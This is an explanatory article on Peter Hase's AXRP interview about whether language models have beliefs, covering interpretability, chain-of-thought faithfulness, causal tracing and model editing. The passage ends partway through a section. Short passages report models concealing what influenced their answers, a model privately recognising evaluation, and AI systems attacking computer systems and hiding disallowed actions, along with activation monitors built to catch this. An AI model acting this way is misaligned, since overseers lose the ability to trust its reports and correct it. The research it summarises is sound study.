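# Peter Hase on AXRP: whether language models have beliefs, and how well training on easy problems carries over to hard ones

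## The interview and the background it assumes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Although nobody entered facts into them one by one, they answer questions about geography, law or chemistry, often correctly, and people readily say that the model knows or believes something. Whether this is ever literally true is a question for philosophers as well as engineers. It also matters in practice, because if a model does have something like beliefs, engineers would like to find them and correct the false ones. A separate problem arises once models take on work that people cannot check, since training normally needs someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

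Daniel Filan interviewed the AI researcher Peter Hase about both problems in episode 35 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), released on 24 August 2024 as *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Hase had just finished a PhD at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he specialized in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems and why they produce their outputs). Hase writes in *About Me* that he then did a residency at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, lists him on its page *Peter Hase* as a Senior Science Associate there and a Visiting Research Scientist at Stanford University.

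The conversation rests on five papers that Hase wrote with others:

- *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), on how to detect a model's beliefs and change them.
- *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which tests whether finding where a model seems to store a fact helps anyone change that fact.
- *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), on why models trained on easy problems do well on hard ones.
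- *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), a paper led by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber, on whether the norms of rational belief apply to language models.
- *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), still forthcoming at the time of the interview, which compares edited models with an ideally rational agent that takes in new information, as Hase explains in *Research Statement*.

### How a language model works

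A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The question "Is Paris in France?" might be five tokens, counting the question mark. The model uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion, the softmax, gives token *i* with score *z*ᵢ the probability exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Suppose "Yes" gets 0.90, "No" gets 0.04, and the remaining 0.06 is spread over all the other tokens. The program picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this step many times for a long answer. The probabilities carry more information than the printed word, since a model that gives "Yes" 0.55 and a model that gives it 0.99 will usually print the same thing.

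The ability to do this comes from *pre-training*. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. The training program gives the model a passage such as "The Louvre is in Paris, the capital of", with the next token hidden. If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.2, the standard measure of error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61; at a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.11. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a great many such adjustments, on text of every kind, the model completes sentences about Paris correctly, although no engineer can say when it learned the fact. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes models as "grown, not built".

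After pre-training alone, a model only continues text. Given "Is Paris in France?", it may continue with "Is Rome in Italy?", as if writing a quiz. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or on feedback, can make the model answer the question instead. In one form of fine-tuning, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Raters will usually prefer a correct answer about Paris, but they can also prefer a wrong answer that is confident or flattering. This is one reason why the output of a model trained this way is an imperfect guide to the information it holds.

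A model's weights stay the same after training. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with every input. Whatever the model has learned about Paris is stored in its weights, and a question about Paris brings some of it into the activations.

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the rest of it in place:

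*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. In the example, attention can bring information about "Paris" and "France" to the position of the question mark, later layers can add to it, and the vector after the last layer determines the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Hase told Filan that interpretability work has shown that the vector approaches its final state gradually across the layers.

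Researchers often examine activations with a *linear probe*. They run the model on many statements, some true ("Paris is in France") and some false ("Paris is in Peru"), and record the vector *h* at some layer for each one. They then train a simple classifier on these vectors, without changing the model. The classifier computes a weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b* and sorts statements by whether the result is above or below zero. If the probe sorts new statements well, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, though the model may not use it.

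Researchers can also work with a model through its prompt alone. *Zero-shot* prompting means asking a question such as "Is Paris in France?" with no worked examples. With *in-context learning*, the prompt first gives worked examples, such as a question about Cairo and Egypt with the answer "Yes" and another about Lima and Japan with the answer "No". The examples change the model's activations but not its weights, and they often improve the answer.

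### Hase's view of interpretability in 2024

Developers already test models on large collections of questions, but Hase argues that interpretability is still needed because tests miss the reasoning behind an answer and can never cover every situation. A multiple-choice exam may show that a model picks the right options about bioweapons or about other people's mental states, but not whether it reached them by a process that will carry over to new cases. Some situations are also hard to set up in advance, such as one where a model behaves differently once it can tell it is dealing with real people. In 2024 Hase did not think the field could yet catch such failures. It was still building the tools, along with evaluations to find out which tools worked.

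His caution came from the field's experience with *saliency maps*, which became popular around 2015 and 2016. These maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's output. For example, a map might suggest that an image classifier had labeled a dog a husky because of the snow in the background. The maps were persuasive but mostly failed to help people in human studies, and theoretical work showed that some of the popular methods can do no better than chance in certain settings. Hase concluded that researchers should judge a method by whether it helps with some further task, such as finding or fixing a model's errors.

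Hase was more positive about work on how models represent things. In work he dates to about 2017, a team led by Been Kim at Google showed that a classifier trained on pictures with and without stripes finds a direction in an image model's activations that measures how stripy a picture is. Anthropic later showed in small demonstration networks that a model can represent more features than it has neurons (its computing units), such as 1,000 features in a space of 784 dimensions. In this arrangement, called *superposition*, each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Hase still called interpreting these directions more an art than a science. A different set of striped pictures can give a different direction, and a person who looks at ten examples to decide what they have in common may see only the patterns that make sense to people.

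The other disappointment concerns models' own explanations. In *chain of thought*, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Hase recalled that some experts in language processing thought this had nearly solved the problem of explanation. Further studies showed that the written reasoning often doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

Later experiments support this, though the size of the problem depends on how it is measured. The usual test adds a hint to the question, such as that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and checks whether a model that changes its answer because of the hint mentions the hint in its explanation. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the responses it had influenced. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had put the figure at 39%. More explicit hints and a looser standard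 for what counts as an acknowledgment probably account for part of the gap, and the model may have changed between the studies. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the explanations that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. This weakens the charge that models routinely give false accounts of themselves, but readers still can't rely on the written reasoning to reveal everything that influenced the answer.

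Hase has since worked on a remedy. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for written reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question, for example one with the hint removed. The training discourages the model from concealing that it follows hints, but not from following them. It raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of hints by 35 points. The gain was only 2 points on more general changes to the question, and the improvement did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer. Before the training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

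### Two traps

Filan suggested that interpretability had mostly progressed by refuting simple pictures of how neural networks work, and Hase agreed. Hase sees two ways to go wrong in deciding what kind of picture should replace them.

One approach is to study only mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to reverse-engineer a network by working out what its components compute and how they pass results to one another. Hase values this work but found it "a little too low-level", and he doubted that anyone could fully reverse-engineer very large models quickly enough to keep up with their deployment. A complete list of the additions to the residual stream that lead a model to answer "Yes" would be correct but of little use for predicting how the model will behave in a different setting.

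The other mistake is to treat models as much more human and rational than they are. Someone who gets the answer "Yes, Paris is in France" from a model may assume that it will also agree that Paris is in Europe, and that it will stick to both answers when the questions are reworded. People who sincerely hold the belief behave that way, but a model may not. Hase thought that 2024's models were still "pretty alien".

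Belief is an attractive concept because it lies between the two. People predict one another's behavior from beliefs and desires without knowing anything about neurons. For example, someone who wants to see the Louvre and believes it is in Paris will book a trip to France. If models had beliefs in a similar sense, researchers could predict a great deal from a short description. Hase's work investigates whether belief is a good abstraction for language models. He regards this as compatible with mechanistic work, although the two tend to attract different researchers. He later took a firmer position in the notice for a talk he gave at the University of Chicago while he was at Anthropic. There he argued that beliefs can explain what models do, in the sense that core knowledge about the world determines their behavior, and that researchers can test such explanations by editing the beliefs.

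### Interpretability since the interview

The largest interpretability groups have since moved away from the complete reverse-engineering that Hase doubted would arrive in time. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, who now prefer to work directly on problems that matter for safety and to measure their progress by experiment. Anthropic's team had the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

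Lindsey expects that reading a model's outputs and chain of thought will catch fewer problems as models improve, because more of the work will happen in the activations alone. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Hase said in 2024 that the field was not yet at the stage of catching safety failures. By late 2026, Lindsey was writing that safety work increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens, and that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

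Hase's lesson about usefulness has also gained support. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field most lacks a standard of evaluation, and that it should judge findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

Some researchers think the mechanisms will be easier to read than Hase and others supposed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons were interpretable in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report more limited support from language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Single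 neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. If this line of work holds up, researchers who keep studying mechanisms would be less likely to get stuck than it seemed in 2024.

A different approach turns activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training gives higher rewards for closer reconstructions. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model, in their words, "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so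 they checked these cases by independent methods.

Researchers still disagree about how much such tools add, even within one company. In another 2026 study, Anthropic researchers asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

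## What it takes for a language model to have a belief

### Carrying information and aiming at truth

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a very low bar for belief. He held that a belief is just an informational state, separate from whatever moves the system to act, and that people may speak of beliefs wherever this helps them predict behavior. Even a thermostat qualifies, because if it registers 17 degrees and someone has set it to 20, anyone can predict that the heating will come on. Similarly, Dennett argued that a scientist could call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" instead of a belief, but would still use it to predict the animal's behavior in the same way.

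In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues adopted this view and added further properties of belief from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. For example, a believer should respond to new information, and its beliefs should be somewhat logically consistent. These properties come in degrees, and a strict threshold would rule out much of what people sincerely say they believe.

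Hase also co-wrote *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), which sets a stricter requirement for belief. The paper rejects a quick argument that a model has beliefs because it knows that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. Its objection is that people can learn from things that know nothing. A dictionary contains information about the world, and tracks in the snow show which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. On this account, they lack a state that is supposed to be true.

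The argument against beliefs in a model that has only had pre-training runs as follows:

1. A false belief is defective simply because it is false. Other representations are different: someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, while someone who wrongly believes it has.
2. Whether an internal state of a model is defective depends on what the model is supposed to do.
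3. A pre-trained model is supposed to give each possible next token the probability that its training text supports, and nothing else.
4. A false representation that helps with this is therefore not defective, so none of the model's states are beliefs.

The conclusion holds even if the model contains a *world model*, an internal representation of the world and of the people who wrote the text. An accurate world model will usually help predict text, but a simpler, inaccurate one might sometimes do better. If many web pages repeat the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, a representation that leads the model to repeat it too will help predict those pages. Hofweber and colleagues assume that language models represent the world, which other researchers dispute.

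They see three ways for a model to acquire the missing standard. Developers can fine-tune it with human feedback that rewards truthful answers, so that its internal states are for tracking truth as well as for prediction. They can give it something like perception of the world, for example through a camera. Or they can pre-train it on text they chose because it is true. Text that just happens to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

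### From human ratings to truth

The first of these matters most in practice, since developers fine-tune nearly all the models that people use, but Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise an objection to it. Human feedback rewards what the raters believe to be true. Suppose raters wrongly think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and reward a model for saying so. The false representation behind that answer helped the model produce what the training rewarded. If a false representation that helps a model predict text is not defective, it is hard to see why this one is.

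A defender can reply that the raters' job is to reward true answers, so the standard is still truth and the raters have failed to apply it. Illusions fool people too, and few conclude from this that humans have no beliefs. But this reply is based on what the developers wanted from the ratings, while the argument about pre-training was based on what the training optimizes. If the developers' wishes count, someone could say that they also pre-train a model to build a truthful assistant.

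Relying on purposes has another odd result. Suppose two developers train models on the same text, with the same settings and random starting point, but one chose the text because it is true and the other because it was cheap. The models would have identical weights and give identical answers, yet only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs.

Filan suggested that whether a model's states aim at truth matters little in practice if those states, combined with something like desires, predict its behavior well. Hase replied that prediction is easier when they aim at truth. An observer can ask an honest model what it believes, watch what it pursues, and work out how it will act in a new situation. This becomes much harder if the model's goals distort its beliefs, as Hase thought human goals sometimes do.

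Filan then gave another reason for tying belief to truth. Behavior alone rarely separates beliefs from preferences. For example, a shopper who walks past a bakery may think the bread is stale or may dislike bread. In decision theory, one can even change an agent's probabilities and preferences together without changing how it acts. Requiring the beliefs to be mostly accurate narrows the possible explanations. Hase liked the idea and suggested an experiment that holds a model's goals fixed, gives it more evidence, and checks whether its behavior changes as a truth-seeker's would. He added that nobody yet knew what models treat as evidence.

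These replies make truth a useful assumption within a functional account like Dennett's, but they do not show that a state needs the right purpose to count as a belief. For prediction, it is enough that the state tends to be accurate, whatever the reason, so Filan's objection holds in that respect.

### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Philosophers call the strength of a belief its *credence* and express it as a number from 0 to 1. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a credence applies to a whole claim. Hofweber and colleagues connect token probabilities to credences with the *Minimal Assent Connection*, which takes a model's credence in a claim *p* from its probabilities for different answers to the question "Is it the case that *p*?"

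The simplest version would use the probability of "yes":

cr(*p*) = P("yes" | Is it the case that *p*?)

Take an invented example in which *p* is the claim that the Seine is longer than the Thames, and "yes" gets 0.55. This figure is too low as a credence, because the model might also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed". The second version therefore adds up the probabilities of every sequence *s* in the set AS of ways to assent:

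as(*p*) = Σ P(*s* | Is it the case that *p*?), for all *s* in AS

Suppose the total is 0.70. It is still too low, because the model might avoid the question, for instance by saying that an AI model cannot discuss such matters. If evasions get 0.25, only 0.05 remains for "no" and other ways to dissent, which add up to ds(*p*) in the same way. The final definition leaves out the evasions:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 0.93

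In practice, using only "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation. Hofweber and colleagues also exclude answers such as "I am quite sure that *p*", which combine assent with a comment on the model's own confidence. Excluding them lets researchers check whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

The definition does not require a model's credences to be coherent. Suppose someone asks the same model whether the Seine is *not* longer than the Thames, and the credence is 0.15. The two credences then add up to 1.08, which breaks the coherence norm that credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

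Anyone who aims at truth has a reason to follow this norm, because incoherent credences can be made more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. The *Brier score* measures the error in a set of credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 0.93 that the Seine is longer and 0.15 that it isn't score 0.027 if it is longer and 1.587 if it isn't. Lowering both by 0.04, to 0.89 and 0.11, reduces the error in either case, to 0.024 and 1.584. James Joyce proved in 1998 that such an improvement is always possible for incoherent credences and never for coherent ones.

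Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the norm applies to models fine-tuned for truthfulness but not to models that have only been pre-trained, which are not irrational when they violate it. Web text is full of contradictions, so a pre-trained model that has learned it well may give both a claim and its negation a probability above 0.5.

It is less certain whether the ratio measures credence at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a token's probability estimates how likely the token is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. Users can also change the probabilities through a setting called *temperature*, which divides every token's score before the softmax. If "yes" at 0.70 and "no" at 0.05 were the only ways to assent and dissent, the credence would be 0.93 at a temperature of 1, but 0.79 at 2 and 0.995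 at 0.5, with no change to the weights. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1. They discuss this for repeated sampling of answers, but it also works for the ratio. Fixing the temperature makes the ratio less arbitrary but doesn't show that it tracks a belief.

The more serious limit is that the Minimal Assent Connection measures only *revealed* belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, so it can't detect dishonesty. Filan imagined a model that thinks Paris is the capital of Italy but says France because it expects a fuss otherwise. The method would assign that model a high credence that Paris is the capital of France. Hase acknowledged that the method assumes the model understands the question and is trying to answer honestly. Hofweber and colleagues doubt whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces,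 which would be necessary to tell whether the model is lying.

### Consistency in 2021

Hase and colleagues had earlier tested whether models' answers were consistent enough to look like beliefs. They fine-tuned models to answer questions or to judge claims true or false. The models had about 100 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

Hase and his coauthors first asked models for the same fact in different words, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" On zsRE, a set of such questions, the models gave the same answer to both questions in 69.5% of pairs. On Wikidata5m, where they had to complete statements about people, the figure was 25.8%. Consistency on zsRE was 91.8% when the original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong, so many of the wrong answers look more like guesses than like false beliefs.

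Their second test used pairs of claims in which the first implies the second, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model judged the first claim correctly, it also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. It follows from the same implication that a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates. The models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time.

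The lower figure is more informative because a model that had learned the two viper facts separately would do well on the forward test without connecting them. The reverse test covers only cases where the model gets the consequence wrong, when a connection between the facts should have changed its other answer. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

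### Larger models in 2026

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the functional account directly. On that account, if a model acts as if it has a belief about a case, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict the model's answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

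They asked nine models for 16 outputs per case. Three of these were judgments of probability and 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and a higher *z* always makes a "yes" decision more likely:

logit P(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

Here logit(*x*) means ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and each type of decision has its own constants α and β. Smolin and Wilder fitted these constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they estimated *z* from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability judgments.

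For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one barely improved the predictions. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

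Smolin and Wilder also worded the same choice in different ways. They might tell a model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least a third, offer a bet that wins two points or loses one, or say that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test. Someone who only cares about the expected result should treat these alike. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept the bet than to screen under the other wordings, while the strongest models showed little difference.

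This is good evidence that belief is a useful concept for describing the stronger models, at least in decisions about a yes-or-no fact. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Their test also doesn't address the truth standard, since a model could act consistently on a number unrelated to the facts.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used a stricter test and found more incoherence. It measured how much a bettor could be certain of winning from a model's stated probabilities. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a profit, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In the example of the two rivers, a bettor could sell half a unit of each bet for 0.54 in total. Exactly one of the bets would win, so the bettor would pay out 0.50 and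 keep a guaranteed profit of 0.04.

The study used 15 models and 100 stock-date pairs. For each pair, the researchers asked for the probabilities of 14 events concerning the next day's return, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, but gave "a small fall or a small rise" 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Splitting a one-unit stake across the three bets guaranteed a profit of about 0.011.

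The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the probabilities coherent would require changing at least one of them by that amount, which averages 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became more incoherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and irrelevant remarks could increase its incoherence tenfold. Randomness explains little of this, since 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently give a coherent set of probabilities when asked the related questions together, but it did not use the same set when answering each question separately.

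The two studies are compatible because Smolin and Wilder's method tolerates noise and tests whether a model's answers rise and fall together, while a Dutch book exposes even small inconsistencies. Both also suggest that the conversation partly creates some of a model's beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which reasoning came before.

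Hofweber and colleagues point out that this kind of incoherence is hard to interpret, because it may mean that a model fails to meet a norm of rationality or that it has faithfully learned from incoherent text. Telling these apart would require training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control.

### A model with many voices

Hase suggested that a model might also give contradictory answers because it has learned from millions of writers and simulates different ones at different times. One wording of a question might bring out the answer of an educated liberal, and another that of a conservative expert in the field. The contradiction would then be between two simulated people, and would be little evidence of what the model itself believes.

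*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied a simple form of this. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters such as Darwin, then used linear probes to check how it represented claims that those characters would have accepted but that are now known to be false. One such claim is that light travels through a substance called the aether. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model stood by them 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims that the character would also have accepted.

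A more intensive method, training a model on a character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, had more effect. The model then defended the false claims 62% of the time when challenged, and the probe scores rose by 0.12. The probes may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model takes it to be true, but the model's responses to challenges support the same conclusion. In light role-play, the model would probably count as holding the character's beliefs under the Minimal Assent Connection, even though its activations still mark many of those beliefs as false.

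This does not fully answer Hase's worry, because his simulated speakers appear without anyone asking for them. Smolin and Wilder's results are more relevant. If a change of wording regularly made the model simulate a different speaker, one number could not have predicted 16 differently worded answers so well. But Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, games and experiments, and a model might switch speakers more often on political questions.

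### Video models and game-playing programs

Neither account of belief requires language. Filan proposed a test for a model that makes videos from written requests. Researchers would edit the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its videos of the sights of Rome should then include the tower, its videos of the sights of Paris should leave it out, and its videos of London should stay the same. Hase agreed that this would closely match the tests on language models, and he was sympathetic to the idea that video models have beliefs. He thought the case would be more convincing if researchers could translate the model's internal representations into sentences, such as a description of how a thrown ball moves.

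On the functional account, there would be good reason to say that a video model that passed has a belief about the tower. The truth standard is harder to meet. Like a language model after pre-training, a video model may have learned only to reproduce its training data, which may include films in which the tower stands somewhere else.

Filan's other example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, fits that standard better. Its developers used the results of finished games to train part of it to predict who would win from a given position. If that part predicts that White will win and Black wins, it has made an error by the measure used to train it.

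## Finding and changing what a model believes

*Model editing* means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact, without retraining the whole model. Changing one answer is easy, but it is much harder to also change everything that depends on it and leave everything else the same.

### What a good edit must do

In 2021, Hase and colleagues illustrated the requirements for an edit with claims about vipers from their consistency tests. If an edit teaches a model that "A viper is a vertebrate", the model should also accept the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" and the consequence that a viper has a brain. The edit should not affect the model's beliefs about whether vipers are venomous, a separate question about the same animal, or whether Chile is a country.

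They then corrected wrong answers in their small models with standard optimizers, the algorithms used to train networks. Single edits produced the right answer 98 to 100% of the time, but with large side effects. On Wikidata5m, the new answer carried over to only 69% of paraphrases, and the models kept just 41% of their answers to other questions about the same person. After ten edits in a row, success fell to 83% on zsRE and 57% on Wikidata5m, where the models kept only 6% of those other answers. An optimizer the researchers had trained to make series of edits did slightly better, at 88% and 58%.

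To see how far the damage spread, they built *belief graphs*. They reversed a model's answer to each claim in turn and drew an arrow from that claim to every other claim whose answer changed as a result. For FEVER, a set of 10,444 true-or-false claims, the graph had 1.88 million arrows, and they could see no reason for most of the ones they inspected. Each of the worst 5% of edits made at least 211 correct answers wrong.

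### Causal tracing and ROME

One way to limit the damage might be to find where a model keeps a fact and change only that place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called *causal tracing* to find it. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

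1. In the clean run, they record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

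The effect of an activation is the difference in the probability of "Seattle" between the last two runs. If the three probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.40, the effect would be 0.35.

Meng and his coauthors traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs mattered much more than attention. Meng and his coauthors concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

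They built an editing method on this idea, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats one weight matrix *W* in a middle-layer MLP as a memory. The memory receives a vector that identifies the subject, the key *k*, and returns a vector with information about the subject, the value *Wk*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes its key by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with its name. It then searches for a new value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces the matrix:

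*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *C* summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by *k* cancels the fraction and leaves *Ŵk* = *v*, so the memory now returns the new value for the Space Needle. The formula gives the change that achieves this while disturbing the other stored values least, in total squared error. The change has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. On zsRE, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

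### Does the location of a fact matter?

ROME's choice of layer rests on the idea that if causal tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, that is the layer to edit. Hase told Filan that his team did not set out to challenge this reasoning. They noticed that for about 20% of facts, tracing pointed to later layers than the ones ROME edits, and thought they could easily improve the method by choosing the layer separately for each fact.

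It did not work when, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that the model already got right. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a falsehood, editing each of nine layers separately. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 would score 0.9.

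At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), although the reasoning predicts that edits there should work best on the facts that tracing places there. At most layers the correlation was close to zero, and in the interview Hase called it zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

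ROME's high success rate could partly explain this. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

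Tracing helped most in a version called Fact Forcing, which imitates the tracing procedure. The researchers add noise to the subject's name and train the model to give the true answer anyway. With ordinary fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained an additional 3% of the variance, which is statistically significant but of little practical use. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

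Hase and colleagues still see some use in causal tracing. It showed that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better at that token than at others. They caution that they tested only short English prompts about simple facts, on models no larger than GPT-J.

### Two explanations

Filan suggested that the result undermines the experiment's assumption that a model stores a fact in a specific place. If editing works just as well outside the place a method identifies, perhaps no such place exists. Hase agreed that they had "probably disproved" this simple picture. He said 10 to 20% of the people he discussed the result with were not surprised, because they had never expected models to store facts this way.

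Hase's explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at layer 5 or 15 may be able to override information the model normally adds at layer 10. A fact could then have a usual location that isn't the only place, or the best place, to change it. Meng and his coauthors had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

The experiment shows that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but not why. Hase called his explanation speculative. A reviewer had asked for an experiment to support it, and the team could not think of a good one. There is also some evidence against it. If information could enter the stream anywhere, the order of the layers should hardly matter. Hase recalled a study of BERT, an older language model, in which swapping two neighboring layers cut accuracy by 2 to 3 points and swapping the first and last cut it by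 about 30. Hase considers even 3 points a substantial loss, though some researchers take the smaller figure as a sign that layers are interchangeable.

Filan proposed a third possibility, that a fact corresponds to a direction in the residual stream rather than to a layer. If so, successful edits at different layers should change the stream in similar ways. Hase did not know of anyone who had tested exactly this.

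### Twelve problems with model editing

Even a method that could change any answer would need a standard for what else should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the field lacks one. They describe twelve open problems (the abstract of the published version counts thirteen) under three headings:

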